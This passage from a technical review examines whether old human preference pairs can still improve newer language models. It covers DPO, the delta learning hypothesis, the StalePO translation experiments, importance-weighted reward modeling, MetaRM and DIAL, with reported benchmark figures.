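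The best evidence for stages comes from training Zephyr on another set of pairs, written by Llama 3. A GPT-4 judge preferred Llama 3's responses to the preferred responses in UltraFeedback 59% of the time. Yet in the first round of training, the Llama 3 pairs raised Zephyr's win rate only to 13.5%, while the UltraFeedback pairs raised it to 20.8%. In a second round, after a first round on UltraFeedback, the Llama 3 pairs raised it to 29.3%, while using UltraFeedback again raised it to 23.8%. If only quality mattered, the Llama 3 pairs should have been better in both rounds.

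But repetition may explain part of this reversal. A second round on UltraFeedback apparently reused the first round's pairs and added only 3 points. When Zephyr trained on its own responses first, the UltraFeedback pairs were new to it in the second round and added 8.5 points. The researchers also measured diversity by the difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair, so their result may reflect a clearer contrast within each pair rather than a wider range of responses.

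The account does make predictions, but most of its success comes from checking whether the policy already writes better responses than those in the dataset. This check is useful before reusing old pairs. It also fits a point in the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) that training on a model's own responses remains limited by what the model can produce. An old dataset may contain good answers that a weak model might never write itself.

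### Good preferred responses and mixed data

Pan and colleagues tested separately how much the preferred and rejected responses in a pair matter. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with DPO on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt. Before training, the model's AlpacaEval win rate was 12.7%. When the rejected response was always the worst of the five, using better preferred responses raised the trained model's win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred response was always the best, changing the rejected response moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%.

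A larger gap between the two responses could have caused the first result, so the researchers also changed the gap while keeping the preferred responses identical. Widening it added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Improving the preferred responses while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

This is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' finding that responses from a stronger policy hardly helped. Model size may partly explain the difference, since Pan and colleagues used a policy about ten times as large, which may generalize better from text it would not generate itself. Pan and colleagues' best responses may also have been fairly likely under their policy, whereas the final online policy in Tang and colleagues' experiment had moved far from its starting point.

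Some fresh data also helped. Pan and colleagues replaced part of the data with pairs in which the rejected response came from the policy. When the preferred responses were good, replacing 10% of the data raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and replacing 20% did no better. When the preferred responses were poor, replacing 10% raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Accuracy on school mathematics also rose slightly, but a measure of truthfulness fell by about two points in the runs with good preferred responses.

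If every rejected response comes from the policy itself and the preferred responses stay fixed, DPO becomes almost the same as fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, as Pan and colleagues showed mathematically. In their experiments, the two methods reached 37.6% and 35.8%. So even with fresh rejected responses, training still depends on the old preferred ones, which becomes a problem once the policy writes better responses than those.

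Li and Khashabi mixed whole pairs, half from UltraFeedback and half from the model being trained. This gave Tulu 3 8B SFT a win rate of 20.6%, compared with 14.2% and 15.2% for the same number of pairs from either source alone. They also found that Llama's own responses worked better for mathematics and coding, by 5.7 and 7.0 points, while UltraFeedback responses worked better for creative writing and recommendations, by about 3 points. But each category contains only a fraction of the benchmark's 805 prompts, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

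*AIR* (2025) reports that mixing within pairs, with one response from the policy and one from another model, beat using pairs of other models' responses by 1.4 points on average and pairs of the policy's own responses by 2.6. A developer with old human comparisons can mix whole old pairs with new ones and keep the labels, but pairing an old response with a new one requires a new judgment because nobody has compared the two.

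### Fresh responses usually come with a model's labels

People cannot label new responses every 10 or even 100 training steps, so a developer who switches from old human comparisons to fresh pairs normally has a reward model or language model label them. The switch then changes both the responses and the labeler. Suppose that fresh responses raise the win rate by 10 points and that replacing human labels with a model's lowers it by 4. The developer would see a gain of 6 and might conclude that the model's labels are at least as good as people's.

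*P²-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that take images as input, compares an existing dataset of human feedback with two sets of pairs made from the model's own responses. It scores how well each pair fits the model before training. The human pairs average −58.5, and the other two sets average 12.4 and 45.6. The human pairs differ from the new ones in both the source of the responses and the way they were labeled, so either could explain a difference in training results.

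Most of the experiments above avoid this by having one model label everything. Sun and colleagues, for example, replaced UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels with PairRM's so that both kinds of pair would reflect the same preferences. These experiments isolate the effect of the responses, but none of them compares old human-labelled pairs with fresh ones, so they don't test the value of the human labels.

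The experiment by Tang and colleagues comes closest to the choice developers face, if the large preference model is treated as the human judge. The offline policy was trained on the judge's own labels for old responses, while the online policy was trained on new responses with less accurate labels from a model that imitated the judge. Online training still did better, so the fresh responses helped more than the worse labels hurt. Real people may be harder to imitate because they disagree with each other, whereas the large preference model was consistent.

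The usual benchmarks could also favour model labels. AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge, and that judge may rate a policy trained on another model's preferences higher than one trained on people's. Separating the effect of the responses' age from that of the labels' source would require four training sets, with old and new responses each labelled once by people and once by a model, and human judges to evaluate the resulting policies.

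## Can old pairs teach a model that already writes better answers than they contain?

The first JavaScript program will always be better than the second, because it at least tries to insert the extra letters, so the old label is still correct. But a newer model that writes a correct program would get worse by copying the first one. Such a pair is useful only if the model can learn what made one answer better (here, attempting every step of the task) without learning to imitate that answer.

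Amazon's translation team found that training with ordinary DPO on pairs of answers weaker than the model's own did not improve the model, while training with a modified loss improved it a lot. Other researchers, however, have improved models with ordinary DPO on such pairs.

### Old corrections and a new translation model

*StalePO* (September 2026) trained GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, on human corrections of translations by earlier systems. In each pair, the rejected response $y_l$ is an old system's translation and the preferred response $y_w$ is a translator's correction of it. The translators never saw GPT-OSS's own translation, $y_b$.

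Such data is stale in the team's sense, meaning that a correction often still beats $y_b$ on a few dimensions of quality but loses on the others. If it wins on none, the model can't learn anything from the pair. In the Hindi data, 55% of the corrections were closer in wording to the old draft than to GPT-OSS's translation, and 24% were closer to GPT-OSS's.

For English–Hindi, the team used a classifier based on another language model, Kimi K2.5, to filter the human corrections that GPT-OSS would learn from. The classifier kept those that replaced formal words with conversational ones, simplified passive sentences or standardized punctuation, which left about 24,000 training pairs. For English–Turkish, the team used 10,000 corrections without filtering.

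### A loss that lowers both responses

The StalePO loss has a preference term and an anchor:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sigma(\tilde r_w)-\sigma(\tilde r_w-\tilde r_l)+\lambda\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\tilde r_w$ and $\tilde r_l$ are the scores of the two responses. They are DPO's implied scores with an added term, which is the third part of the method:

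$$\tilde r(x,y)=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\alpha\sum_t \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big]\right)$$

The preference term tends to make both responses less likely, the rejected one more so. When $\alpha=0$ and both scores start at zero, StalePO's loss has a slope of 0 for the preferred score and 0.25 for the rejected one, so the first step makes only the rejected response less likely. DPO would raise the preferred score and lower the rejected one with equal force. Once the rejected score has fallen to −1, StalePO's slopes are 0.05 and 0.20, so training also lowers the preferred score, about a quarter as strongly as the rejected one. The term comes from *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), which recommends it for models that already write better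 responses than the preferred ones.

When training lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, the total probability of other responses must rise. The anchor penalizes training for making the model's own translation, $y_b$, less likely. The penalty is $\log 20\approx 3$ if $y_b$ becomes 20 times less likely, and zero if it becomes more likely.

The sum over $t$ compares the two models' predictions for each token. A response's total probability can stay the same while the model raises one token's probability too much and lowers another's. KL divergence is never negative, so these changes can't cancel in the sum.

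### Results in Hindi and Turkish

Seven automatic judges built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each translated segment for legal compliance, markup, terminology, local formats, style, accuracy and fluency. The table gives the change in pass rates on 5,000 English–Hindi segments, in percentage points. (Company policy kept the team from publishing the rates themselves.)

| Training | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | All seven checks |
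|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the corrections | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Downward term only | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| Downward term and anchor | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +7.4 |
| StalePO (all three parts) | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 |

Professional translators reviewed 2,000 segments and found a similar gain of 13.8 points on all seven checks together. They also found a loss of accuracy, though a smaller one of 3.5 points, mostly from minor cases of text left untranslated.

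The team concludes that all three parts are necessary, but the downward term and the anchor produced half the gain without the token-level term. The team reports no run with only the anchor and the token-level term, and it trained each model only once.

StalePO improved English–Turkish by 4.6 points, while DPO lowered it by 0.2. The gains were spread over style, terminology, fluency and accuracy, and human translators did not check them. The smaller improvement than in Hindi may be due to the lack of filtering, but GPT-OSS also started with fewer style errors in Turkish and had fewer than half as many training pairs. Comparing the two languages therefore doesn't show how much of the Hindi result depended on the model that selected the corrections.

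The old corrections would have been a poor test of the new model. When the team used them as references for BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, imitation scored 8.4 points above the untrained model and StalePO scored lowest of all the methods. But StalePO often wrote the Hindi transliteration of an English word, as the style guide requires, where the human correction still had a formal Hindi word. It seems to have gone further in the direction of the corrections than the corrections did. The untranslated text may come from taking this tendency too far.

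### Pairs of weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) that the difference between two responses can improve a model even if neither is better than what the model already writes. They hypothesized that for some natural pairs of a better and a worse response, imitating the better one doesn't help the model, or harms it, but preference training on the pair raises the quality of the model's responses above that of the better one.

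The first test used a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs where the answer with three headings was labeled better than the one with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 1.1. When both answers had three headings, it stayed close to the original, at 6.1. So the model learned from the pairs whether to write more or fewer headings, but not how many to write.

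In the experiment closest to reusing old data, Geng and colleagues started with UltraFeedback and removed every response from a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on Chatbot Arena. The remaining pairs came from weaker models of earlier generations. They also paired Llama 3.1 8B's answers with those of the smaller 3B model. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Model trained | Preferred over rejected | Source of the labels | Before | Imitation | DPO |
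|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weak models' answers | GPT-4 | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Weak models' answers | GPT-4 | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own over Llama 3.2 3B's | Model size | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

DPO on the old pairs helped both models, but the stronger one gained only 0.6 points.

The gains were larger when Geng and colleagues generated about 265,000 new pairs for Tülu 3 8B SFT. Each pair had answers from two models, and they always labeled the larger model's answer as better. Training Tülu 3 8B SFT to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B over those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B raised its average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which has responses from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave 63.0.

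Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 57.5 and scored twice as high in competition mathematics as Tülu, the model it helped to train. It was therefore not really weaker than Tülu, and some of the gain may be ordinary learning from better answers. Qwen 2.5 1.5B is a clearer case of a weaker model, since it averaged only 45.8. Training Tülu to prefer its answers to those of a 0.5B model still raised Tülu's average to 59.3.

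Labeling pairs by model size is crude, but GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the size-based labels, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a similar average of 62.9. These results show that the difference between weak answers can contain a useful signal. Because no person judged these pairs, the results don't show that old human labels capture that signal.

Geng and colleagues then varied which models wrote the responses in each pair. Results improved as the average gap between the two responses grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. The preferred response needed to be about as good as Tülu's own, but making it much better added little. Pan and colleagues, who trained the same Tülu model, argue that a larger gap helps mostly because the preferred response is better. The two findings are consistent if many of Pan and colleagues' weaker preferred responses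 were worse than Tülu's own. Their main benchmark, AlpacaEval, may also be more sensitive to the quality of the preferred responses.

Two of the 21 combinations made Tülu worse. Both paired a preferred answer from a 72B model with a rejected one from a 14B or 32B model, and training on them lowered the probability of both answers. Geng and colleagues suggest that this taught Tülu to avoid good answers. StalePO lowers both probabilities on purpose, which makes sense only when the model already writes better answers than those in the pair.

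### Why the difference can be enough

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of their hypothesis for linear classifiers. A student classifier learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a less accurate teacher. Each classifier is a vector, and its accuracy depends on its angle to the true vector $\theta^*$. On average, training moves the student in the direction $\theta_c-\theta_r$, the better teacher's vector minus the worse one's (both scaled to length 1). The better teacher is at a smaller angle to $\theta^*$, so this difference points partly toward $\theta^*$ even if both teachers are poor.

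The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the student's, better teacher's and worse teacher's angles to $\theta^*$, and let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of their scaled vectors perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The student improves at first if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\ >\ \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\ e_c-e_r\rangle$$

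The left side is the useful signal, and the right side measures how much the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own. In high dimensions, randomly chosen errors are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the right side is usually close to zero. In more than 2,000 dimensions, if the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student.

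The improvement can be very small, however. If the three errors in this example are exactly perpendicular, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2%. With further training it falls toward 57%, because the errors accumulated from the teachers outweigh what the student had learned before. A student that starts at 95% can gain only about 0.003 points from the same teachers. The theorem therefore shows that a student can learn from weaker teachers, but that the same labels become less useful as the student improves. Language models gained much more in the experiments, so the linear case can't explain the whole effect.

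### Preference training in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used this method on a larger scale to train the reasoning models described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on its open language models. It labeled answers from Qwen3 32B as preferred over answers from Qwen3 0.6B on up to 200,000 prompts, again based on model size.

On ten benchmarks, a development version with 7 billion parameters averaged 70.3 before this stage. Imitating the preferred answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO raised it to 72.9. This confirms that training on the contrast between two answers can help even when imitating the preferred one hurts. The developers suspect that imitation hurt because the model had already seen better reasoning examples in its earlier training. But Qwen3 32B itself averaged 83.2, so the experiment doesn't show a model learning from answers worse than its own.

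Another experiment, on the version that answers without long reasoning, did include older data. Preference data from the previous generation, OLMo 2, raised the new model's average from 51.9 to 55.5. The developers then rebuilt the dataset with newer models and a newer GPT judge, but the average was no better, at 55.4. They think the newer models were all so good that the preferred and rejected answers hardly differed. Adding weak models and always rejecting the worst answer raised the average to 57.4, and combining these pairs with pairs labeled by model size raised it to 60.4. The old pairs were thus as useful as the newer ones were before the developers increased the contrast between answers, though a language model had labeled both sets.

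*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in mathematical reasoning. Pairs from 7B and 3B models improved an 8B reasoning model about as much as pairs with checked answers from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. Imitating the 7B model's answers made the 8B model worse.

Lee and colleagues also tried to find out what the difference consists of. When all the answers came from one 4B model, DPO raised accuracy from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, whether the preferred and rejected answers were right or wrong, and even when wrong answers were preferred to right ones. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. But part of such a small gain could also come from DPO training in general, whatever the labels.

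### Unwanted differences

A consistent difference between two models can also be one that nobody wants the new model to learn. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Guessing that the answer with bullet points is the preferred one, and flipping a coin when both or neither have them, is then right 75% of the time. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give the general formula. If the preferred model shows a feature with probability $p_c$ and the rejected one with probability $p_r$, and the answers are independent, the feature predicts the label with accuracy

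$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

More pairs from the same two models don't reduce this bias.

In experiments by Curci and colleagues, DPO on the original OLMo 2 data, with responses from many models and labels from a language model, raised a 1B model's average by 4.8 points. Pairs labeled by model size, with answers from only two models at a time, lowered it by 0.1 points on average. In the Qwen3 pairs, the preferred answer was longer 82% of the time. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such length bias, but for one pair of models, a classifier could still tell preferred from rejected answers fairly well by formatting alone. Drawing answers from nine models helped three of the four models they trained, but less than the original data did.

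This result conflicts with the large gains that Geng and colleagues reported. They trained on twice as many pairs, and their model was larger than most of those that Curci and colleagues trained. The preferred answers in Geng and colleagues' best dataset were also slightly shorter on average, so the model could not improve simply by learning to write longer answers. The Olmo 3 developers limited the length difference in chat pairs to 100 tokens for the same reason.

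The bias can affect behavior that matters more than formatting. Training Tülu to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's answers over those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B reduced its average resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) from 90.1 to 74.7. The larger Qwen model is easier to jailbreak than the smaller one, which probably explains the drop. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that such pairs can also make a model agree with users too readily, even when the prompts have nothing to do with agreement. The effect grew with the number of pairs, and reversing the labels removed most of it.

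Human comparisons of many models' answers should be less vulnerable, because the same model's answers win some comparisons and lose others. Amazon's translation data lacked this protection because an old system wrote every rejected response and a human editor corrected every preferred one.

### Why did DPO fail on the translations?

The Amazon team attributes this to DPO controlling only the difference between two responses, which means it can raise the probability of an inferior correction. DPO moved GPT-OSS slightly toward the corrections, raising its BLEU score by 1.7 points. But the same risk exists when both answers come from weak models, and DPO worked in that case. On GPT-OSS, DPO also left all seven pass rates within about one point of where they started, so it seems to have barely changed the model rather than damaged it.

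Weak training may be part of the reason. The team tuned $\beta$ separately for each method but reports a single learning rate for all of them, and it trained only a small set of added parameters. Geng and colleagues used more than ten times as many pairs on a much smaller model. Still, StalePO improved the Hindi translations by 15 points under the same conditions, so the pairs contained a usable signal.

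How the two answers in a pair differ probably matters too. Answers written separately by two models can differ in general habits, such as working step by step or giving more detail. The model being trained may already have these habits and only need to use them more often, on any prompt. A correction shares much of its draft's wording and differs mainly in particular word choices, which a score for the whole sentence may not single out. The anchor and token-level term could help for that reason. These explanations remain guesses until someone trains one model on both kinds of pair with both losses.

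### What old pairs can still teach

The evidence that old pairs can teach a stronger model is best when the qualities they favor are still desirable at that model's level. Style and tone are good candidates, since a preference for conversational Hindi applies to good translations as well as poor ones. Attempting every part of a task, which separates the two JavaScript programs, should also carry over. Such lessons help only if the new model still falls short on the qualities they teach.

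Old pairs are a poor guide to how far a model should take a preferred trait. Annotators who preferred a program with two comments to one with none did not say whether twenty would be better. The model that produced 81 headings followed a real pattern in its pairs, but far beyond their range. Developers have to set the limit another way, such as by stopping training early or restricting length. In Olmo 3, scores on one chat benchmark and one logic benchmark peaked after 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while a mathematics score was still rising.

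Errors that the old models never made are harder to correct, because the old pairs contain no relevant contrast to extrapolate from. If a new model writes the encryption correctly but calls a software library that doesn't exist, comparisons between programs that failed to insert the right letter don't specifically train it to avoid that error.

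## Can old human labels be adapted without collecting new ones?

Developers can reuse old human labels in new ways, and several experiments have produced better models by doing so without new human judgments. In the experiment with the clearest theory, however, most of the gain seems to come from a change to the KL penalty, which does not involve the labels.

### Giving some old pairs more weight

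Ackermann and colleagues explained why more comparisons of the old kind don't fix a reward model for a new policy. They also proposed a remedy that needs no new comparisons. They use importance weighting, a statistical method that gives an old example more influence if it is more likely to occur under the new conditions.

The chance of getting a particular labeled pair from a policy is the product of four probabilities: that the prompt $x$ comes up, that the policy writes $y_w$, that it writes $y_l$, and that a person prefers $y_w$. The weight is this product for the new policy divided by the same product for the old one:

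$$w=\frac{p(x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y_l\mid x)\,\Pr(y_w\text{ beats }y_l)}{p(x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_l\mid x)\,\Pr(y_w\text{ beats }y_l)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The first and last factors cancel because the prompts and the people are the same whichever policy wrote the responses. The labels therefore need no correction, and only each pair's weight in the average changes. If the new policy is twice as likely to write one response and three times as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times as much. These factors no longer cancel if the prompts or people's standards have changed, so weighting can't correct for either change.

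With unlimited data, minimizing the weighted loss on old pairs gives the best reward model for the new policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues checked this in a toy problem where each response is a point on a plane and the reward model is too small to represent the true reward everywhere. A policy trained against a fixed reward model improved at first, then got worse. When they retrained the reward model between stages using exact weights, the policy came close to the best possible in three stages.

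Weighting can use only the pairs that a dataset contains. In the earlier example of answer length, a linear reward model learned a slope of 2.5 points per 100 words from answers of 100 to 250 words. Weighting would favor the longest old pairs, where the preference for length is weakest. If only pairs comparing 200-word and 250-word answers counted, the slope would fall to 1.5. That is closer to the best slope for new answers of 400 to 700 words, but still far from it, since the best slope is about −4.6.

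Estimating that slope would require pairs in which both answers are long. Suppose that one in a thousand of the old policy's answers exceeds 400 words. Then both answers are that long in one pair in a million, and a dataset of 278,496 pairs, the number Ackermann and colleagues used with language models, probably contains none.

### Why exact weights don't work for language models

A language model gives every possible response some probability, so the importance weight is always defined, but it can be enormous. If the new model's log-probabilities for the two responses are 100 nats higher in total than the old model's, the pair's weight is $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, and that one pair would outweigh the rest of the dataset.

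A rough calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities for a response is normally distributed, and let $D$ be the KL divergence between the policies. By a standard approximation, $n$ weighted pairs are then worth about

$$n\,e^{-4D}$$

unweighted ones. At a divergence of 2 nats, 278,496 pairs are worth about 93. At 5 nats they are worth less than one. RLHF often moves a policy by tens of nats.

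Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns $e^{100}$ into $e^{0.1}\approx 1.1$. In their main experiments, they also compare the new policy with a mixture of 90% old and 10% new. If $\rho$ is the exact weight, the one they use is

$$\tilde w=\left(\frac{\rho}{0.9+0.1\rho}\right)^{0.001}$$

The fraction can't exceed 10 however large $\rho$ becomes, so the final weight can't exceed $10^{0.001}\approx 1.002$. A pair that has become 100 nats less likely still gets a weight of 0.90. The reward model therefore trains on nearly the same average as before.

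### Retraining in stages

The full method, off-policy corrected reward modeling, begins with ordinary RLHF, in which the policy trains on 100,000 of its own responses against a reward model fitted in the usual way. The researchers then compute a weight for every old pair and use these weights to retrain the reward model on the same pairs and labels. They also make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, because the retrained reward model should be accurate near that policy. They then reset the part of the algorithm that predicts average reward and train the policy on another 100,000 responses.

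The labels in these experiments came from a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters, which also judged the results. The table gives the share of prompts on which the gold model preferred the trained model's response to a reference response. Standard training used PPO, except for the largest model, where the researchers used a related algorithm.

| Task and model | DPO | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
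|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. In the summary experiments, standard training and the three-stage method each used 300,000 responses, and the two-stage method used 200,000, so using more responses can't explain the advantage. The gain remained when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied both the labels and the final judgments, with 57.0% for standard training and 70.4% for the three-stage method. The three-stage method took somewhat longer, at 653 minutes instead of 549 on eight GPUs.

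### How much does the weighting explain?

To separate the parts of the method, Ackermann and colleagues ran variants of the summary experiment with the 1-billion-parameter model, once each.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Standard, with the reward predictor reset | 60.0% |
| Standard, with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

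Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate by 7.9 points. The paper doesn't give the length of that run. If it used 200,000 responses, it should be compared with two stages, and retraining the reward model added another 1.1 points. If it used 300,000, retraining added 4.2. Moving the reference therefore accounts for about two thirds to nine tenths of the total gain. In the three-run experiment, results for the same method had a standard deviation of about 2 to 3 points, so even a 4.2-point gain from retraining could be mostly chance.

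Retraining could also help without any weighting. Two reward models fitted to the same pairs in a different random order make somewhat different mistakes. The second may not share the accidental errors that the policy has learned to exploit. A run that retrained the reward model with equal weights would test this, but the paper reports none. It does report two-stage runs with different exponents and no mixing of the old and new policies:

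| Exponent | Weight of a pair that became 100 nats likelier | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.3 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 20 | 72.2% |

Standard training scored 64.4% in this comparison. If the weights caused the improvement, stronger weights should have had a visible effect, for better or worse, but the results follow no pattern. Retraining more often also gave worse results, although in theory each update requires new weights. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the reward predictor, which is inaccurate for a while after each reset.

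Moving the reference probably helps so much because a fixed reference keeps penalizing the policy for every good response that the first stage made likelier. Once the reference moves, that penalty drops to zero and the policy can improve further. Weakening the penalty also helped, but less than the full method. The old reward model was apparently still a useful guide beyond the point where the original penalty had stopped the policy.

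This is encouraging for anyone with old labels, but it has little to do with correcting them. Moving the reference was supposed to be safe because the weighted reward model would be accurate near the new policy, and weights this close to 1 give little reason to expect that. The win rate still rose with more stages, to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five, so the policy had not yet gone too far in this task.

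Importance weighting also requires the probability that the old policy gave each response, so a developer needs access to that policy. For HelpSteer3, the developer would need all 17 source models. Weighted Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO, avoids this by using only the new policy's probabilities to weight pairs. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this weighting is correct only if the old policy was equally likely to write every response. In their tests, the method beat ordinary DPO in three of six settings.

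### Widening the gaps between new responses

A developer usually has plenty of new responses that nobody has labeled. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, used such responses to adapt the reward model. They had noticed that the reward model's scores for a policy's responses to the same prompt became more similar as the policy trained. Razin and colleagues showed that such low reward variance slows training.

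Their method, MetaRM, first measures how far apart the scores are:

$$J(\phi)=\text{average of }\ \sigma\big(|r_\phi(x,y_i)-r_\phi(x,y_j)|\big)$$

over pairs of the current policy's responses to the same prompt. It then takes a trial step that widens these gaps, from $\phi$ to $\phi'=\phi+a\nabla J(\phi)$, where $a$ is a small number. At $\phi'$, it computes the ordinary loss on old human comparisons and uses the gradient of that loss to update the original $\phi$. For small steps,

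$$\mathcal{L}(\phi')\approx\mathcal{L}(\phi)+a\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\phi)\cdot\nabla J(\phi)$$

The added term is lowest when a change that widens the gaps between new responses also reduces the loss on old pairs, so training favors features that matched people's choices in the old data and vary among the new responses.

But $J$ depends only on the size of each gap. If the reward model scores the worse of two new responses 0.71 and the better one 0.70, the trial step pushes the scores further apart in the wrong order. Only old pairs that contain a relevant contrast can reverse that order.

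Dou and colleagues tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used human comparisons of summaries and Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons of chat responses. In each round, they adapted the reward model to the latest policy's responses and trained the policy with PPO. People then compared the resulting model's responses to 100 prompts per task with those of a model trained by ordinary PPO, without knowing which model wrote which response.

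| Task | MetaRM better | Tie | Ordinary PPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 58% | 24% | 18% |
| Helpfulness | 67% | 28% | 5% |
| Summaries | 54% | 19% | 27% |

This is closer to reusing old human data than the experiments with a gold reward model were, because people supplied both the original labels and the final judgments, and the responses in the chat comparisons came from Anthropic's models, not from Llama.

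The size of the benefit is less certain. The researchers compared plain PPO with the best of four or five rounds for each task, chosen by win rate against the starting model. They report no run in which an unadapted reward model got the same number of rounds, so part of the gain may come from the extra training. They also measured the reward model's accuracy only on held-out old comparisons, where it was about the same as before, so it is unclear whether the wider gaps on new responses were right.

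After the third round in chat and the fourth in summaries, the win rate against the starting model, as judged by people, fell by 4 to 8 points. With 100 prompts, any one of these drops could be due to chance, but the win rate fell in all three tasks, and it also fell when GPT-4 was the judge. One explanation is that the old pairs contained no more information about the differences between new responses, so further rounds only reinforced the reward model's existing ranking.

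### Making new responses look like old ones

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) changes how the reward model represents responses. A reward model turns each text into a list of numbers, called its representation, and computes the score from that. If new responses have representations like those of old ones, what the model learned from the old labels might also apply to the new ones.

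The DIAL method adds a second component, a critic, which estimates how far apart the old and new representations are. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set would have to move to match the other set. Training adjusts the underlying language model to shrink this distance, using unlabeled new responses, while the scoring component continues to learn from the labeled old pairs.

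Wu and Choudhury justify this with an upper bound:

$$\text{error on new pairs}\ \leq\ \text{error on old pairs}+\tfrac{K}{2}\,W$$

Error is the average probability that the reward model gives to the wrong response, $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, and $K$ limits how quickly the score can change with distance. If $K=1$ and $W=0.2$, the error can rise by at most 10 percentage points. But the bound depends on the distance between the texts, which training doesn't change. Training only shrinks the distance between their representations, and two texts of very different quality can end up with the same representation.

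In the length example, DIAL could match the two sets of answers by treating 400-word answers like the old 100-word ones and 700-word answers like the old 250-word ones. The reward model would then prefer the longest new answers, as before. DIAL could match the sets just as well by treating 700-word answers like the 100-word ones and 400-word answers like the 250-word ones, which would give the right preference. Without labels on the new answers, the distance can't distinguish the two matches.

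Wu and Choudhury give a similar warning, using the task of finding the odd one out in a list of foods. If the odd item is always a vegetable among fruits in the old data and always a fruit among vegetables in the new data, the representations of the two datasets can match while the reward model learns the wrong rule. In their experiments on such lists, DIAL still raised average accuracy on new categories from 32% to 56%, compared with 20% for guessing.

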